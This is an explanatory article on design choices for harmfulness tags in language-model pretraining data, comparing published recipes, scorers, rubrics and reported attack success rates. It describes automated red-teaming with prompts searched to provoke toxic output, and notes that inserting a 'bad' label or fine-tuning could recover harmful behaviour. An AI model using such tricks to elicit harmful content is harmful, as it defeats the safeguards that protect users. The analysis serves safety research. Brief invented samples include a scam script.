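# Design choices for harmfulness tags in pretraining data

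## What a harmfulness tag does during training

A harmfulness tag is a token or short phrase that developers add to a language model's training text to mark a passage as harmful or harmless. Developers keep the harmful passages in the training data because they want the model to learn from them and recognise similar text without producing more of it.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Pretraining* is the long initial phase of training, in which a model goes through billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The *next-token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Measured in bits, the loss on a single token is 1 if the model gave it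 a probability of 1/2, and about 6.6 if the model gave it 1/100. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss. Afterwards, in *post-training*, developers use much less text to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

This loss is computed the same way for an encyclopedia article and a thread of racial abuse. On the abusive thread, the loss falls when the model gives abusive words a high probability. A model that predicts web text well will therefore readily produce abuse when the preceding text makes abuse likely.

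### Deleting harmful text or labelling it

The obvious way to deal with harmful pretraining data is to delete it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data from Beam's pretraining corpus. Deletion also appeals to developers who publish a model's weights, since anybody can retrain such a model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives the main argument for deletion, that filtering pretraining data is safer because safeguards from post-training are still weak. It also concedes that filtering is hard to get right for information with both harmful and legitimate uses.

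Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that deleting harmful text reduces a model's capability, and that a less varied corpus can make the model less robust and more biased. There is some evidence that deletion can also make a model less safe. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained one model on raw web text and another only on the text with the safest rating. They then fine-tuned both on school mathematics and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model produced the harmful content. The rate was 38.8 percent for the model trained on raw text and 43.8 percent for the one trained on safe text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that safe-only pretraining was the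 least safe of their options when they tested models straight after pretraining, under ordinary sampling. The two teams overlap and share datasets, so this confirmation is weaker than an independent result would be.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, from none up to a quarter of the corpus. Models that saw more 4chan text produced more toxic output, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, so simple classifiers could detect it more accurately from the internal activations. When the researchers pushed the activations away from toxicity during generation, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on none, as long as the share of 4chan text was not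 too high. The training text had no harmfulness tags, so the result supports keeping harmful text but does not yet support tagging it.

### What the label adds to the prediction

Call the text so far the context $c$, the text still to come $x$, and the kind of text $f$. Let $f$ have two values, good and bad. Ordinary pretraining never shows $f$ to the model, which has to estimate it from the context and average over the possibilities:

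$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c)$$

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this equation with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences in the context raise the estimated probability that the text is from Reddit, and the predictions shift accordingly. So whoever writes the context, including a deployed model's users, controls $p(f \mid c)$. If a label gives $f$ in advance, $p(f \mid c)$ drops out and the model predicts from $p(x \mid c, f)$ alone. *Conditional training* is ordinary next-token training on text with such labels, so that the model learns what text follows each one.

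Here is a small example with invented numbers. In the raw corpus, a neutral opening sentence about meeting the new neighbours leads to abuse 10 percent of the time. Once the corpus has labels, abuse follows the same sentence 1 percent of the time after a "good" label and 60 percent of the time after a "bad" one. Those three numbers fix the share of each label. If $g$ is the share of "good" among passages that open this way, then

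$$0.01\,g + 0.60\,(1-g) = 0.10, \qquad g = \frac{0.50}{0.59} \approx 0.85$$

About 85 percent of these passages carry "good" and 15 percent carry "bad". These shares are $p(f \mid c)$ for one opening, and the shares in the whole corpus may be quite different. A model trained without labels continues this opening with abuse 10 percent of the time. With a model trained on the labels, a developer who puts "good" in front of every prompt lowers that rate to 1 percent. The rate does not reach zero because about 8.5 percent of the abuse that follows this opening was mislabelled "good".

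Deleting every "bad" passage would also bring the rate down to 1 percent, since the model would then learn only $p(x \mid c, \text{good})$. With labels, the model also learns $p(x \mid c, \text{bad})$ and keeps it in its weights. That helps if the model has to recognise abuse or respond sensibly to a context that is already abusive. It is a risk if the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon, because an attacker who can insert the "bad" label or retrain the model may be able to recover it. Based on this reasoning alone, I would expect the case for tags to be stronger for abuse than for weapons.

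How hard does training push the model to use the label? That depends on how much the label says about the coming text that the context has not already said. The measure for this, called conditional mutual information, is the right-hand side of

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

Here $Y$ is the upcoming text, $F$ is the label and $C$ is the context, as they vary over the corpus. $H$ is entropy, the average loss that even a perfect predictor cannot avoid. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model can get its loss below $H(Y \mid C)$ only by making its predictions depend on the label, and that doing so can take the loss at most $I(Y; F \mid C)$ below that level.

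Labels provide the most information when the text before them looks innocent. In the example, let $Y$ record only whether abuse follows. The entropy of $Y$ is 0.47 bits without the label and 0.22 bits with it, so the label provides 0.25 bits. Suppose a hostile opening replaces the neutral one and 95 percent of passages are now "bad", while the chance of abuse stays at 60 percent for passages labelled "bad" and 1 percent for the rest. The label then provides only 0.06 bits, because it is easy to predict from the opening.

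When the model generates text, there is no real continuation for a label to describe, so the label no longer improves prediction. The model's output still depends on the label, so a developer can use the label to control the output.

If the loss counts the tag like any other token, the model also learns to predict the tag from the text, $p(f \mid c)$, and so can detect harmful text. *SafeBeam*, a decoding method from Maini and colleagues, uses this ability to extend several candidate continuations in parallel and drop those after which the harmfulness tag is likely. *Loss masking* prevents the model from learning this, because the model reads the tag tokens but the training procedure leaves them out of the loss.

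### The parts of a tagging scheme

A *scorer*, which is a classifier or language model, gives each segment of text a harmfulness score using written criteria called the *rubric*. A *segment* is the text that one label describes, and it can be a sentence, a chunk of fixed length or a whole document. The *threshold* is the lowest score that gets the harmful label. Some schemes use more than two labels and divide the scale into *buckets*, which are ranges of scores that share one label.

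The model learns what a tag means only from whatever distinguishes text with one label from text with another, including the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer flags swearing but passes politely worded instructions for fraud, "harmful" will come to mean something close to "rude".

A model trained only on labelled text may do badly on text without labels, which is what most users type. One precaution is *label dropout*, leaving the labels off a random fraction of the text; Korbak and colleagues did this for 1 percent of sentences. Another is a *cooldown*, a last phase of pretraining on text without labels, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), where the labels were web addresses. With either precaution, the model also learns to imitate whatever abuse the unlabelled text contains, because, by the mixture equation, the best prediction on that text is again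 the average over good and bad.

### Three meanings of "the tagged fraction"

A statement that 5 percent of a corpus "is tagged" could refer to any of three quantities.

The *flagged share* is the fraction of the corpus that the scorer and threshold mark as harmful. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored about 500 million documents from 0 to 5 and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. That gave 27.6 billion of 500 billion tokens, a flagged share of 5.5 percent. Yet they annotated about 10 percent of the documents, because they added a harmless sample with as many tokens as the harmful one. (Their annotations were short moral reflections and not tags, but the arithmetic is the same.)

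*Label coverage* is the fraction of the corpus that went through labelling, whatever the label. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) had a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for every 2,000-token sample. Only 4.14 percent of samples scored 0.5 or higher, and nine in ten of those (3.73 percent of the corpus) got a phrase labelling them toxic. Another 31.13 percent of the corpus, drawn from samples that scored below 0.1, got a phrase labelling them non-toxic. The remaining 65 percent or so got no label, so label coverage was about 35 percent and the flagged share was about 4 percent. A missing label in that corpus didn't show whether a sample was toxic. Maini and colleagues tag only harmful passages, so a missing tag means that the scorer rated the passage safe, and untagged passages count as covered.

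The *insertion rate* is the share of token positions in a flagged passage where the tag is inserted. Maini and colleagues compared rates of 3, 5 and 10 percent and chose 5. Sam and colleagues describe the procedure as a 5 percent chance of a tag at each token position, so a flagged passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 tags.

These are easy to mix up, particularly because a typical flagged share and a typical insertion rate are both near 5 percent. Suppose a developer scored all 500 billion tokens in Minder and colleagues' corpus and tagged the harmful part at a 5 percent insertion rate. Label coverage would be 100 percent and the flagged share 5.5 percent. The tags would add up to about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the corpus.

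### From control codes to harmfulness tags

The method goes back at least to *CTRL* (2019), in which Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model with a *control code* in front of every training sequence. They took most codes from information that came with the text, such as its source or web address, so nobody had to score anything. The code changed how the model continued a prompt. "A knife" led to a scene of screaming after the horror code and to a four-star product review after the reviews code. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) applied the idea to toxicity on a small scale, adding attribute tokens to roughly 150,000 documents and further pretraining OpenAI's GPT-2 on them. In 2023, researchers began using such labels in pretraining from scratch. Prabhumoye and colleagues put toxicity phrases in front of whole samples, while Korbak and colleagues marked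 individual sentences as good or bad. Maini and colleagues introduced the harmfulness tag under that name in 2025, inserting a special token, "potentially unsafe content", at scattered points in flagged passages. Castillo and colleagues have since replaced the single label with a vocabulary of 844 features, which the model receives through a channel separate from the text.

### The choices

Anyone who wants to add harmfulness tags to a corpus has to decide:

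- what the tag should mean, and so what the rubric tells the scorer to look for
- where the threshold lies
- whether two labels are enough or the scale needs more buckets
- whether one label describes a sentence, a chunk or a document
- whether the tag goes before the text, inside it or after it
- whether it is a special token, a phrase in plain words or a signal in a separate channel
- how much of the corpus to label
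- when in pretraining the labels start, and whether a cooldown follows

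## Two complete tagging recipes and their results

Korbak et al. and Maini et al. each made all of these choices, and they differed on nearly every one. Both teams describe almost every step from the raw text to the model's output.

### A label before every sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model, small even for 2023, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. They used 3.32 billion tokens, the amount given by a published scaling rule for a model of that size. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

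The researchers scored the text with Detoxify, a public classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Detoxify was trained on short online comments, so they split each document into sentences with the SpaCy library and scored each sentence. They put a "good" token before sentences that scored below a very low toxicity threshold and a "bad" token before the rest.

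If only the second sentence of a three-sentence forum post is over the threshold, the model would read this, with the labels shown in brackets: "[good] We moved in last week. [bad] The neighbours are idiots. [good] Bins go out on Tuesday." Training was otherwise ordinary, and the loss counted the labels as well as the words. After the first sentence, the model would therefore have to predict the next label, and then predict the next sentence given that label.

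The researchers started each generation with the label "good". The model can also write labels itself, so after a harmless sentence it might produce "bad" and then a toxic sentence. They prevented this by setting the probability of both label tokens to zero during generation. Every sentence after the first therefore had no label in front of it, whereas only 1 percent of training sentences were unlabeled. The test samples were at most 128 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of a single "good" would wear off over several pages.

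The researchers drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The mean toxicity was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained on labels, about 13 times lower. These are average probabilities, so even the ordinary model rarely wrote anything toxic when unprompted. The scores of the most toxic samples were also about ten times lower for the model trained on labels.

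Detoxify both assigned the labels and graded the results, which is a weakness of this test. If Detoxify misses some kind of abuse, the model learns it as "good" text, and the test then counts the same abuse as harmless.

### Labels compared with filtering and three other methods

Korbak and colleagues trained models of the same size with four other methods that use the same toxicity scores. They compared the models' general ability partly by fine-tuning each on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

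| Training method | What happens to toxic text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The model learns to predict it like any other text | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | The model learns to predict it after a "bad" label | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Documents with high average toxicity drop out, and the rest repeat to fill the token budget | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Training lowers the probability of the words in toxic sentences | 68.8 |
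| Advantage-weighted regression | Sentences count for less if they score worse than a learned estimate | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Sentences count for less the more toxic they are | 58.2 |

A model with no pretraining at all averaged 53.4 on the same tasks.

They also had GPT-3, a far more capable model, write 4,096 short texts $x_i$, and compared the probability that GPT-3 gave each text with the probability that their own model $\pi$ gave it:

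$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)}$$

A smaller distance from GPT-3 means the model predicts text more like GPT-3 does. For the model trained on labels, each text began with "good". Conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the smallest distance from GPT-3 of the five methods that used the scores.

Filtering came closest to conditional training, with a GLUE average only 0.4 points lower, which is within the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. The difference was clearer on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training and filtering did worse. The researchers also tested all the methods on leaked personal information and badly formatted Python code. In both cases, filtering reduced general ability the most, although it produced the best-formatted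 code.

The comparison between labels and filtering varies the unit of text as well as the method, because the labels apply to sentences while the filter removes whole documents. The filter therefore discards harmless sentences in the documents it removes and keeps toxic sentences in otherwise polite documents. Some of the advantage of labels may come from applying them to single sentences. A filter that removed single sentences would make the comparison fairer, though it would leave gaps in the text.

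The poor results of reward-weighted regression are also hard to interpret. The method multiplies a sentence's loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is minus the toxicity probability, and the chosen setting was $\beta = 1$. Even a sentence to which Detoxify assigns a toxicity probability of 1 keeps a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the model still learns a good deal from it. This run and the advantage-weighted one also used batches 16 times as large as those in the other runs. They therefore made one sixteenth as many parameter updates on the same number of tokens, which may explain some of the lost ability.

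### Toxicity under repeated attack

Unprompted samples are an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that would provoke toxic output, starting from a pool of difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored each prompt by the average toxicity of 512 completions, sampled four prompts, favoring the highest-scoring ones, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples. InstructGPT then wrote 20 new prompts, which were added to the pool. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the search ten times for each model.

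Toxicity rose with each round for every training method and was still rising after the tenth. The model trained on labels stayed far less toxic than the ordinary model, by up to an order of magnitude. The most effective prompts against the ordinary model were strings of insults, and its replies to them had an average toxicity of 0.96. The highest average for the model trained on labels was 0.16.

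Unlikelihood training resisted these attacks much better, with a highest average of 0.008. This is the only toxicity test that conditional training lost, probably because unlikelihood training makes toxic words less likely in every context, whereas conditional training does so only after "good", and an insulting prompt is strong evidence that more insults will follow. But unlikelihood training did badly on LAMBADA when the target was toxicity.

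The attacker in this test could write only the prompt. The researchers placed the "good" label before the prompt and blocked the "bad" label in the reply. The test therefore does not cover an attacker who can insert the "bad" label.

### A warning token scattered through harmful text

Maini and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using the architecture, data sources and settings of SmolLM2, an openly documented small model. The corpus combined educational web pages with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Training ran for 600 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as in the earlier experiment.

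The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two cheaper models then scored the full corpus: the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, given the same written instructions, and a small classifier trained on scored examples. Each text received the higher of the two scores, because the researchers preferred flagging some harmless text to missing harmful text.

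Most of the later steps rewrite harmful text, and only the last one tags it:

- **Rephrasing.** The language model Llama 3.1-8B rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. In one case, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- **Refusals.** Texts with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and gives a reason.
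- **Moral education.** Llama 3.1-8B turned those dialogues into articles like those on educational websites.
- **Tags.** A program inserted the warning token at random before about 5 percent of the words in each unsafe passage, but never before the first word.

Safe text gets no tags. In a flagged passage, the first tag appears after about 20 words on average, so the opening often looks the same as that of a safe passage. Sam and colleagues, who reused the method, say the loss includes the tags.

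After pretraining, the researchers trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For models pretrained with tags, they also included a small share of tagged completions in this training data to preserve the tag's meaning. They could then generate text with SafeBeam, which uses the model's predictions of the tag to avoid harmful continuations.

### What each addition did to the attack success rate

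Maini and colleagues measured attack success rates after pretraining, after instruction training, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave the pretrained models the beginnings of harmful texts to continue, and gave the models at the two later stages harmful requests from four standard test sets.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction training | After mathematics fine-tuning |
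|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three models look safe after instruction training. The mathematics problems contain nothing harmful, yet fine-tuning on them undid most of the ordinary model's safety. Maini and colleagues therefore used the last column to compare their interventions. They call the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, but without SafeBeam the figure rose from 0.7 to 23.0 percent.

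They then started from the safest data and added one type of data at a time:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rephrased text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% in the chart, 20.0% in the text | −2.1 or −5.1 |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | about 8% | about −15 or −12 |

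The paper gives two different figures for moral education. The chart's figure, 23.0 percent, is more likely to be right because it matches the one for safety pretraining in the main results. The paper says that moral education brought the largest gain, but by either figure its gain was smaller than those from rephrasing and refusals. The researchers report a single number for each step, so a change of two points could easily be noise. The gains also depend on the order of the steps, and refusals might have helped more if they had come before the rephrased text.

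Adding the rewritten data hardly changed general ability. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8 percent for raw text and 42.9 percent with all the rewritten data, although accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.2 to 33.3 percent. The comparison does not include a model pretrained with tags, so it supports the claim of undiminished performance for the rewriting but not for tagging.

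### How much of the last drop comes from the tags

The last step is the largest in the series, but the published figures don't establish that the tags caused all of it. The 8.3 percent comes from a model that had tags in its training data and also used SafeBeam to generate its answers, so it doesn't measure how a model trained with tags performs when it generates text in the ordinary way.

The answer depends on whether the model that scored 23.0 percent, with safety pretraining but without SafeBeam, was trained with tags. If it wasn't, the fall to 8.3 percent is the joint effect of tags and SafeBeam, and the paper gives no way to separate the two. If it was, it scored the same as the model in the series that had only the rewritten data, so tags alone would have made no difference on this test and SafeBeam would account for all 14.7 points. The paper never states whether the model had tags,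 but it presents the two results as the same safety pretraining with and without SafeBeam, which suggests that it did.

Other things may also have changed in the last step. Models with tags saw tagged examples during instruction training, and the untagged models did not. The earlier steps had replaced harmful web text with rewritten versions, but the tags go into the unsafe passages themselves, so the tagged run may have put some raw harmful text back into the corpus, though the paper does not specify how much. SafeBeam is a form of beam search, which looks for a highly probable answer instead of sampling words at random, and this might change the attack success rate even without the tag.

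Two more test runs of the tagged model, one with ordinary sampling and one with plain beam search that ignores the tag, would help a lot to separate these effects. Sam and colleagues trained versions with and without tags, though mainly to study when in pretraining the interventions should begin. A simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in the final layer of the model trained with tags. So tags do seem to change what the model represents, even before SafeBeam uses them, but this doesn't establish that the model also behaves more safely under ordinary sampling.

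SafeBeam relies on the tags, so the 8.3 percent result requires them. But a developer who adds tags without changing generation has no good reason to expect a result near 8 percent.

It is also unclear how much SafeBeam reduces helpfulness. Maini and colleagues tested models on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, but their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusal. The chart for that test compares ordinary pretraining with safety pretraining and has no separate result for SafeBeam. Their instructions to the judge include a category for answers in which the warning token appears and cuts the answer short. Sam and colleagues suggest replacing such answers with a standard refusal, which would be safe but would not help someone with a harmless question.

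### Which scores trigger the tag

In the second recipe, Maini and colleagues tag every segment "identified as unsafe", and their published algorithm takes an "unsafe text segment" as its input. Neither description gives the score at which a segment counts as unsafe, which someone would need to reproduce the recipe. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version mentions only flagging "unsafe content".

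The cutoff for the tag could plausibly be a score of 1 or a score of 4. The researchers treat a score of 0 as safe throughout, and they tuned their scorers mainly to catch everything that scores 1 or more, which suggests that any score above 0 triggers the tag. But they reserved refusals for scores of 4 and 5, and they might have done the same with the tag. A text can score 1 for the word "damn", so with the lower cutoff the same tag would mark both mild swearing and instructions for violence.

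The released model does not resolve this. The same research group published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*. Its description lists scoring, rephrasing and refusal training, and the name of the model file adds moral education. Neither mentions tags, so this is probably the version trained without them, and SafeBeam would have no trained tag to look for. Maini and colleagues describe their code as open source on their project page, so the cutoff may be recorded in the code.

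### The two recipes side by side

The headline results cannot show which recipe is better, because they measure different things. Korbak and colleagues report a thirteenfold fall in the average toxicity of text generated without a prompt. Maini and colleagues report how often a model complies with harmful requests after further training, a rate that fell from 38.8 to 8.3 percent.

| Choice | Korbak and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
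|---|---|---|
| Model and training text | 124 million parameters, 3.32 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens |
| Meaning of the tag | Toxic in the sense of a rude comment | Unsafe in a broad sense, from profanity to dangerous advice |
| Scorer | Detoxify | The higher score from a language model and a small classifier |
| Threshold | Toxicity probability of 0.00056 | Not stated |
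| Number of labels | Two, "good" and "bad" | One warning, with no label for safe text |
| Segment | Sentence | Passage of unstated length |
| Position | Before the sentence | At random points inside the passage |
| Form | Special tokens | Special token |
| Share of text with a label | 99 percent of sentences | Only text that counts as unsafe |
| Timing | All of pretraining | All of pretraining, plus some of the instruction data |
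| Use during generation | Start with "good" and block both labels | Avoid continuations where the warning is likely |

Several of these choices depend on one another. Korbak and colleagues control the model by requesting harmless text, which works only because harmless sentences had their own label in training. The second recipe has no such label. It controls the model through SafeBeam, which checks the probability of the warning token at every step, so the token must be able to appear anywhere in a harmful passage. A tag that only appeared at the start would be of little use to SafeBeam when a text turns harmful halfway through.

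Changing one design choice can stop a recipe from working. For example, loss masking would make SafeBeam useless, but starting generation with the "good" label should still work because the labels would still be in the model's input during training.

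## Deciding what the tag should mean

The developer decides what the tag means before training begins, by writing the rubric that the scorer follows. Calling the token "toxic", "unsafe" or "dangerous" doesn't change that meaning. More training doesn't change it either, because the loss falls whenever the model matches the labels, even when the labels are wrong.

A label's name can also describe its effect poorly. Castillo and colleagues use 844 features as labels, each with a plain-language description. They picked the features whose descriptions best matched a requested behaviour, and compared them with settings fitted from labelled examples of that behaviour. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A learned correction raised it to 0.41. These features come from patterns in another model's activations, so the mismatch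 may be smaller for a tag that starts from a written rubric.

### The 0-to-5 safety rubric

Maini and colleagues wrote their rubric as instructions for a language model. The table sorts its main criteria by type.

| Score | Wording | Subject | Advice and encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | Respectful | No adult themes, violence or crime | |
| 1, minimally unsafe | Mild swearing such as "damn", slang | Alcohol, mild romance, passing mention of stressful topics | |
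| 2, slightly unsafe | Minor insults, sarcasm | Brief, indirect mention of politics, religion or controversy | Mild medical, legal or financial advice with no professional backing or disclaimer |
| 3, moderately unsafe | Stereotypes and insults about social groups, without aggression | Non-graphic sex, moderate violence, brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime | |
| 4, clearly unsafe | Strong profanity, slurs | Extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to crime | Detailed advice that could lead to harm, encouragement of self-harm or violence |
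| 5, highly unsafe | Hate speech, violent threats | Graphic sexual content involving crime, private information published without consent | Promotion of illegal or harmful acts, or instructions for them |

The scale's stated purpose is to judge whether a text suits schools, public use and general audiences, so it works much like an age rating for films. It combines rudeness, subject matter, unsuitability for children and real danger in a single score. The scorer gives the highest level that applies rather than adding up points. A page with one slur therefore gets the same 4 as a page that encourages self-harm, and a sober article that briefly mentions a suicide gets the same 3 as a page of ethnic stereotypes.

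The levels also overlap. The rubric's worked example is a sentence saying that "we should overthrow the government" because its members are corrupt. Maini and colleagues score it 4, but they explain that it advocates an illegal act, which would fit level 5 just as well.

An age rating is a reasonable way to choose pages for rewriting with more context, which was one of its uses, but it is less suitable for the tag. Maini and colleagues describe the tag as a warning to read the surrounding text with caution, which a history of lynching does call for. However, SafeBeam uses the same tag to determine what the model should avoid writing. If pages with low scores get the tag, SafeBeam will steer the model away from wine, religion and home remedies as well as threats.

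How the scoring model applies the rubric also matters. In trials, Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to a light-hearted article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing illegal activity. Maini and colleagues chose neither model as a scorer, but the two they did choose also flag some safe pages as harmful. Such errors can also affect the evaluation, because Sam and colleagues used scores under this rubric to label both the safe and the unsafe text when they tested how cleanly their models separate the two.

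### Rudeness

Detoxify, the scorer in the sentence-label recipe, targets a much narrower category, comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The training labels for one Detoxify model combine ratings from up to ten people per comment, according to the model's page, Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*.

This definition assumes a discussion that someone might leave. Textbooks and manuals for fraudsters contain no such discussion. Most pretraining text is not a comment thread, so the score often measures a property that doesn't apply to the text.

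*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises the same definition in Perspective API, a popular toxicity-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit is closing at the end of 2026. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions for annotators accepted either condition alone. Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it may well have inherited this looser meaning.

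Toxicity scores depend heavily on vocabulary. Unitary warns that swearing is likely to make a comment count as toxic regardless of tone or intent, even in a self-deprecating joke. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also misclassifies counterspeech, in which people argue against hate, as hate. If tags were based on such scores, a developer who asked for "good" text would get fewer mentions of gay people and less opposition to bigotry.

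A tag's meaning can change while its name stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. A developer who scored half a corpus before such an update and half after it would teach the model two different concepts under the same tag.

### Discussing a harm and promoting it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) separates text about a harm from text that promotes it. *Toxic* pages promote a harm or give instructions for it, *Topical* pages discuss it neutrally, and *Safe* pages have nothing to do with it. For example, an encyclopedia's history of riots is Topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic. The scheme covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and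 self-inflicted harm.

This distinction affects a lot of text. In a million pages from FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus, Mendu and colleagues found that 3.9 percent were Toxic and 10.6 percent were Topical. If a developer tagged every page about a harm, nearly three quarters of the tagged pages would be neutral discussion, and the model would learn to associate the tag mainly with news, health advice and history.

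Intent is harder to score than vocabulary, though. Two experts labelled 491 pages and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, given a detailed prompt, found 79 percent of all the pages they labelled Toxic but only 61 percent of the Toxic pages in the hate and violence category.

Mendu and colleagues then used GPT-4 Omni's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier small enough to run on a whole corpus. For hate and violence, HarmFormer found 44 percent of the pages that GPT-4 Omni had labeled Toxic, and 41 percent of the pages HarmFormer flagged were false alarms. Across the five categories, most of its false alarms were pages that only report hateful words or violence. So the scheme makes the right distinction for a history of lynching, but the classifier often fails to apply it.

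### Dangerous knowledge

A filter for weapons-related text is based on what a reader could learn from the text. Tone and intent hardly matter, because a dry virology paper may help an attacker more than a page of threats.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. For the last phase of training, a list of suspicious terms alone would have removed 9.4 percent of documents. Adding a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to separate the target from general biology reduced this to 5.0 percent, so nearly half of the documents with suspicious terms were kept. They took their target from an existing test of weapons-related knowledge and left open where harmful knowledge begins.

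A classifier given a written definition of harmful content can do well in a test and still fail on real data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On synthetic documents, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. On real pretraining data, filtering with the small model alone reduced the language model's knowledge of weapons, but adding the prompted classifier as another step slightly raised that knowledge instead. The researchers suggest that the synthetic documents differed from real ones, and that examples may convey harm better than a prompt does. The harmless test documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, so they were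 probably easier to classify than real borderline papers.

Tags are a poor tool for weapons knowledge because, as Chen and colleagues note, the model still learns it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that tendencies such as toxicity don't depend on precise facts, whereas weapons knowledge comes from a small set of documents. That would explain why their models filtered for weapons knowledge withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, while models filtered for general harm did not consistently resist such attacks better than unfiltered ones. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to delete weapons knowledge from the data and leave it out of the tag's meaning.

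### Four passages under four definitions

Four invented passages make the differences concrete:

- A history of lynching: "In 1920 a mob in Duluth lynched three Black men. Photographers sold postcards of the bodies."
- A polite scam script: "Ring pensioners in the morning and say: 'I'm from your bank's security team. Could you kindly read me the code we just sent?'"
- A profane but friendly post: "Holy shit, you passed! So fucking proud of you."
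- A chemistry lesson: "Chlorine needs one more electron to fill its outer shell, so it reacts readily. Waterworks use it to kill bacteria."

The labels below come from applying each definition by hand, with allowance for Detoxify's known reaction to swearing. Real scorers might disagree.

| Passage | 0-to-5 rubric | Detoxify score | Safe, Topical or Toxic | Weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
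| History of lynching | 3, perhaps 4 | Probably low | Topical, hate and violence | No |
| Scam script | 5 | Low | Toxic, illegal activities | No |
| Friendly post | 1 or 4 | High | Safe | No |
| Chemistry lesson | 0 | Low | Safe | No, though a keyword list might catch "chlorine" |

A tag based on Detoxify would mark only the friendly post, and a tag for Toxic text would mark only the scam script, yet a developer could call either tag "harmful". With Detoxify's labels, the scam script would count as "good" text, so the model would learn to write it when asked for "good" text.

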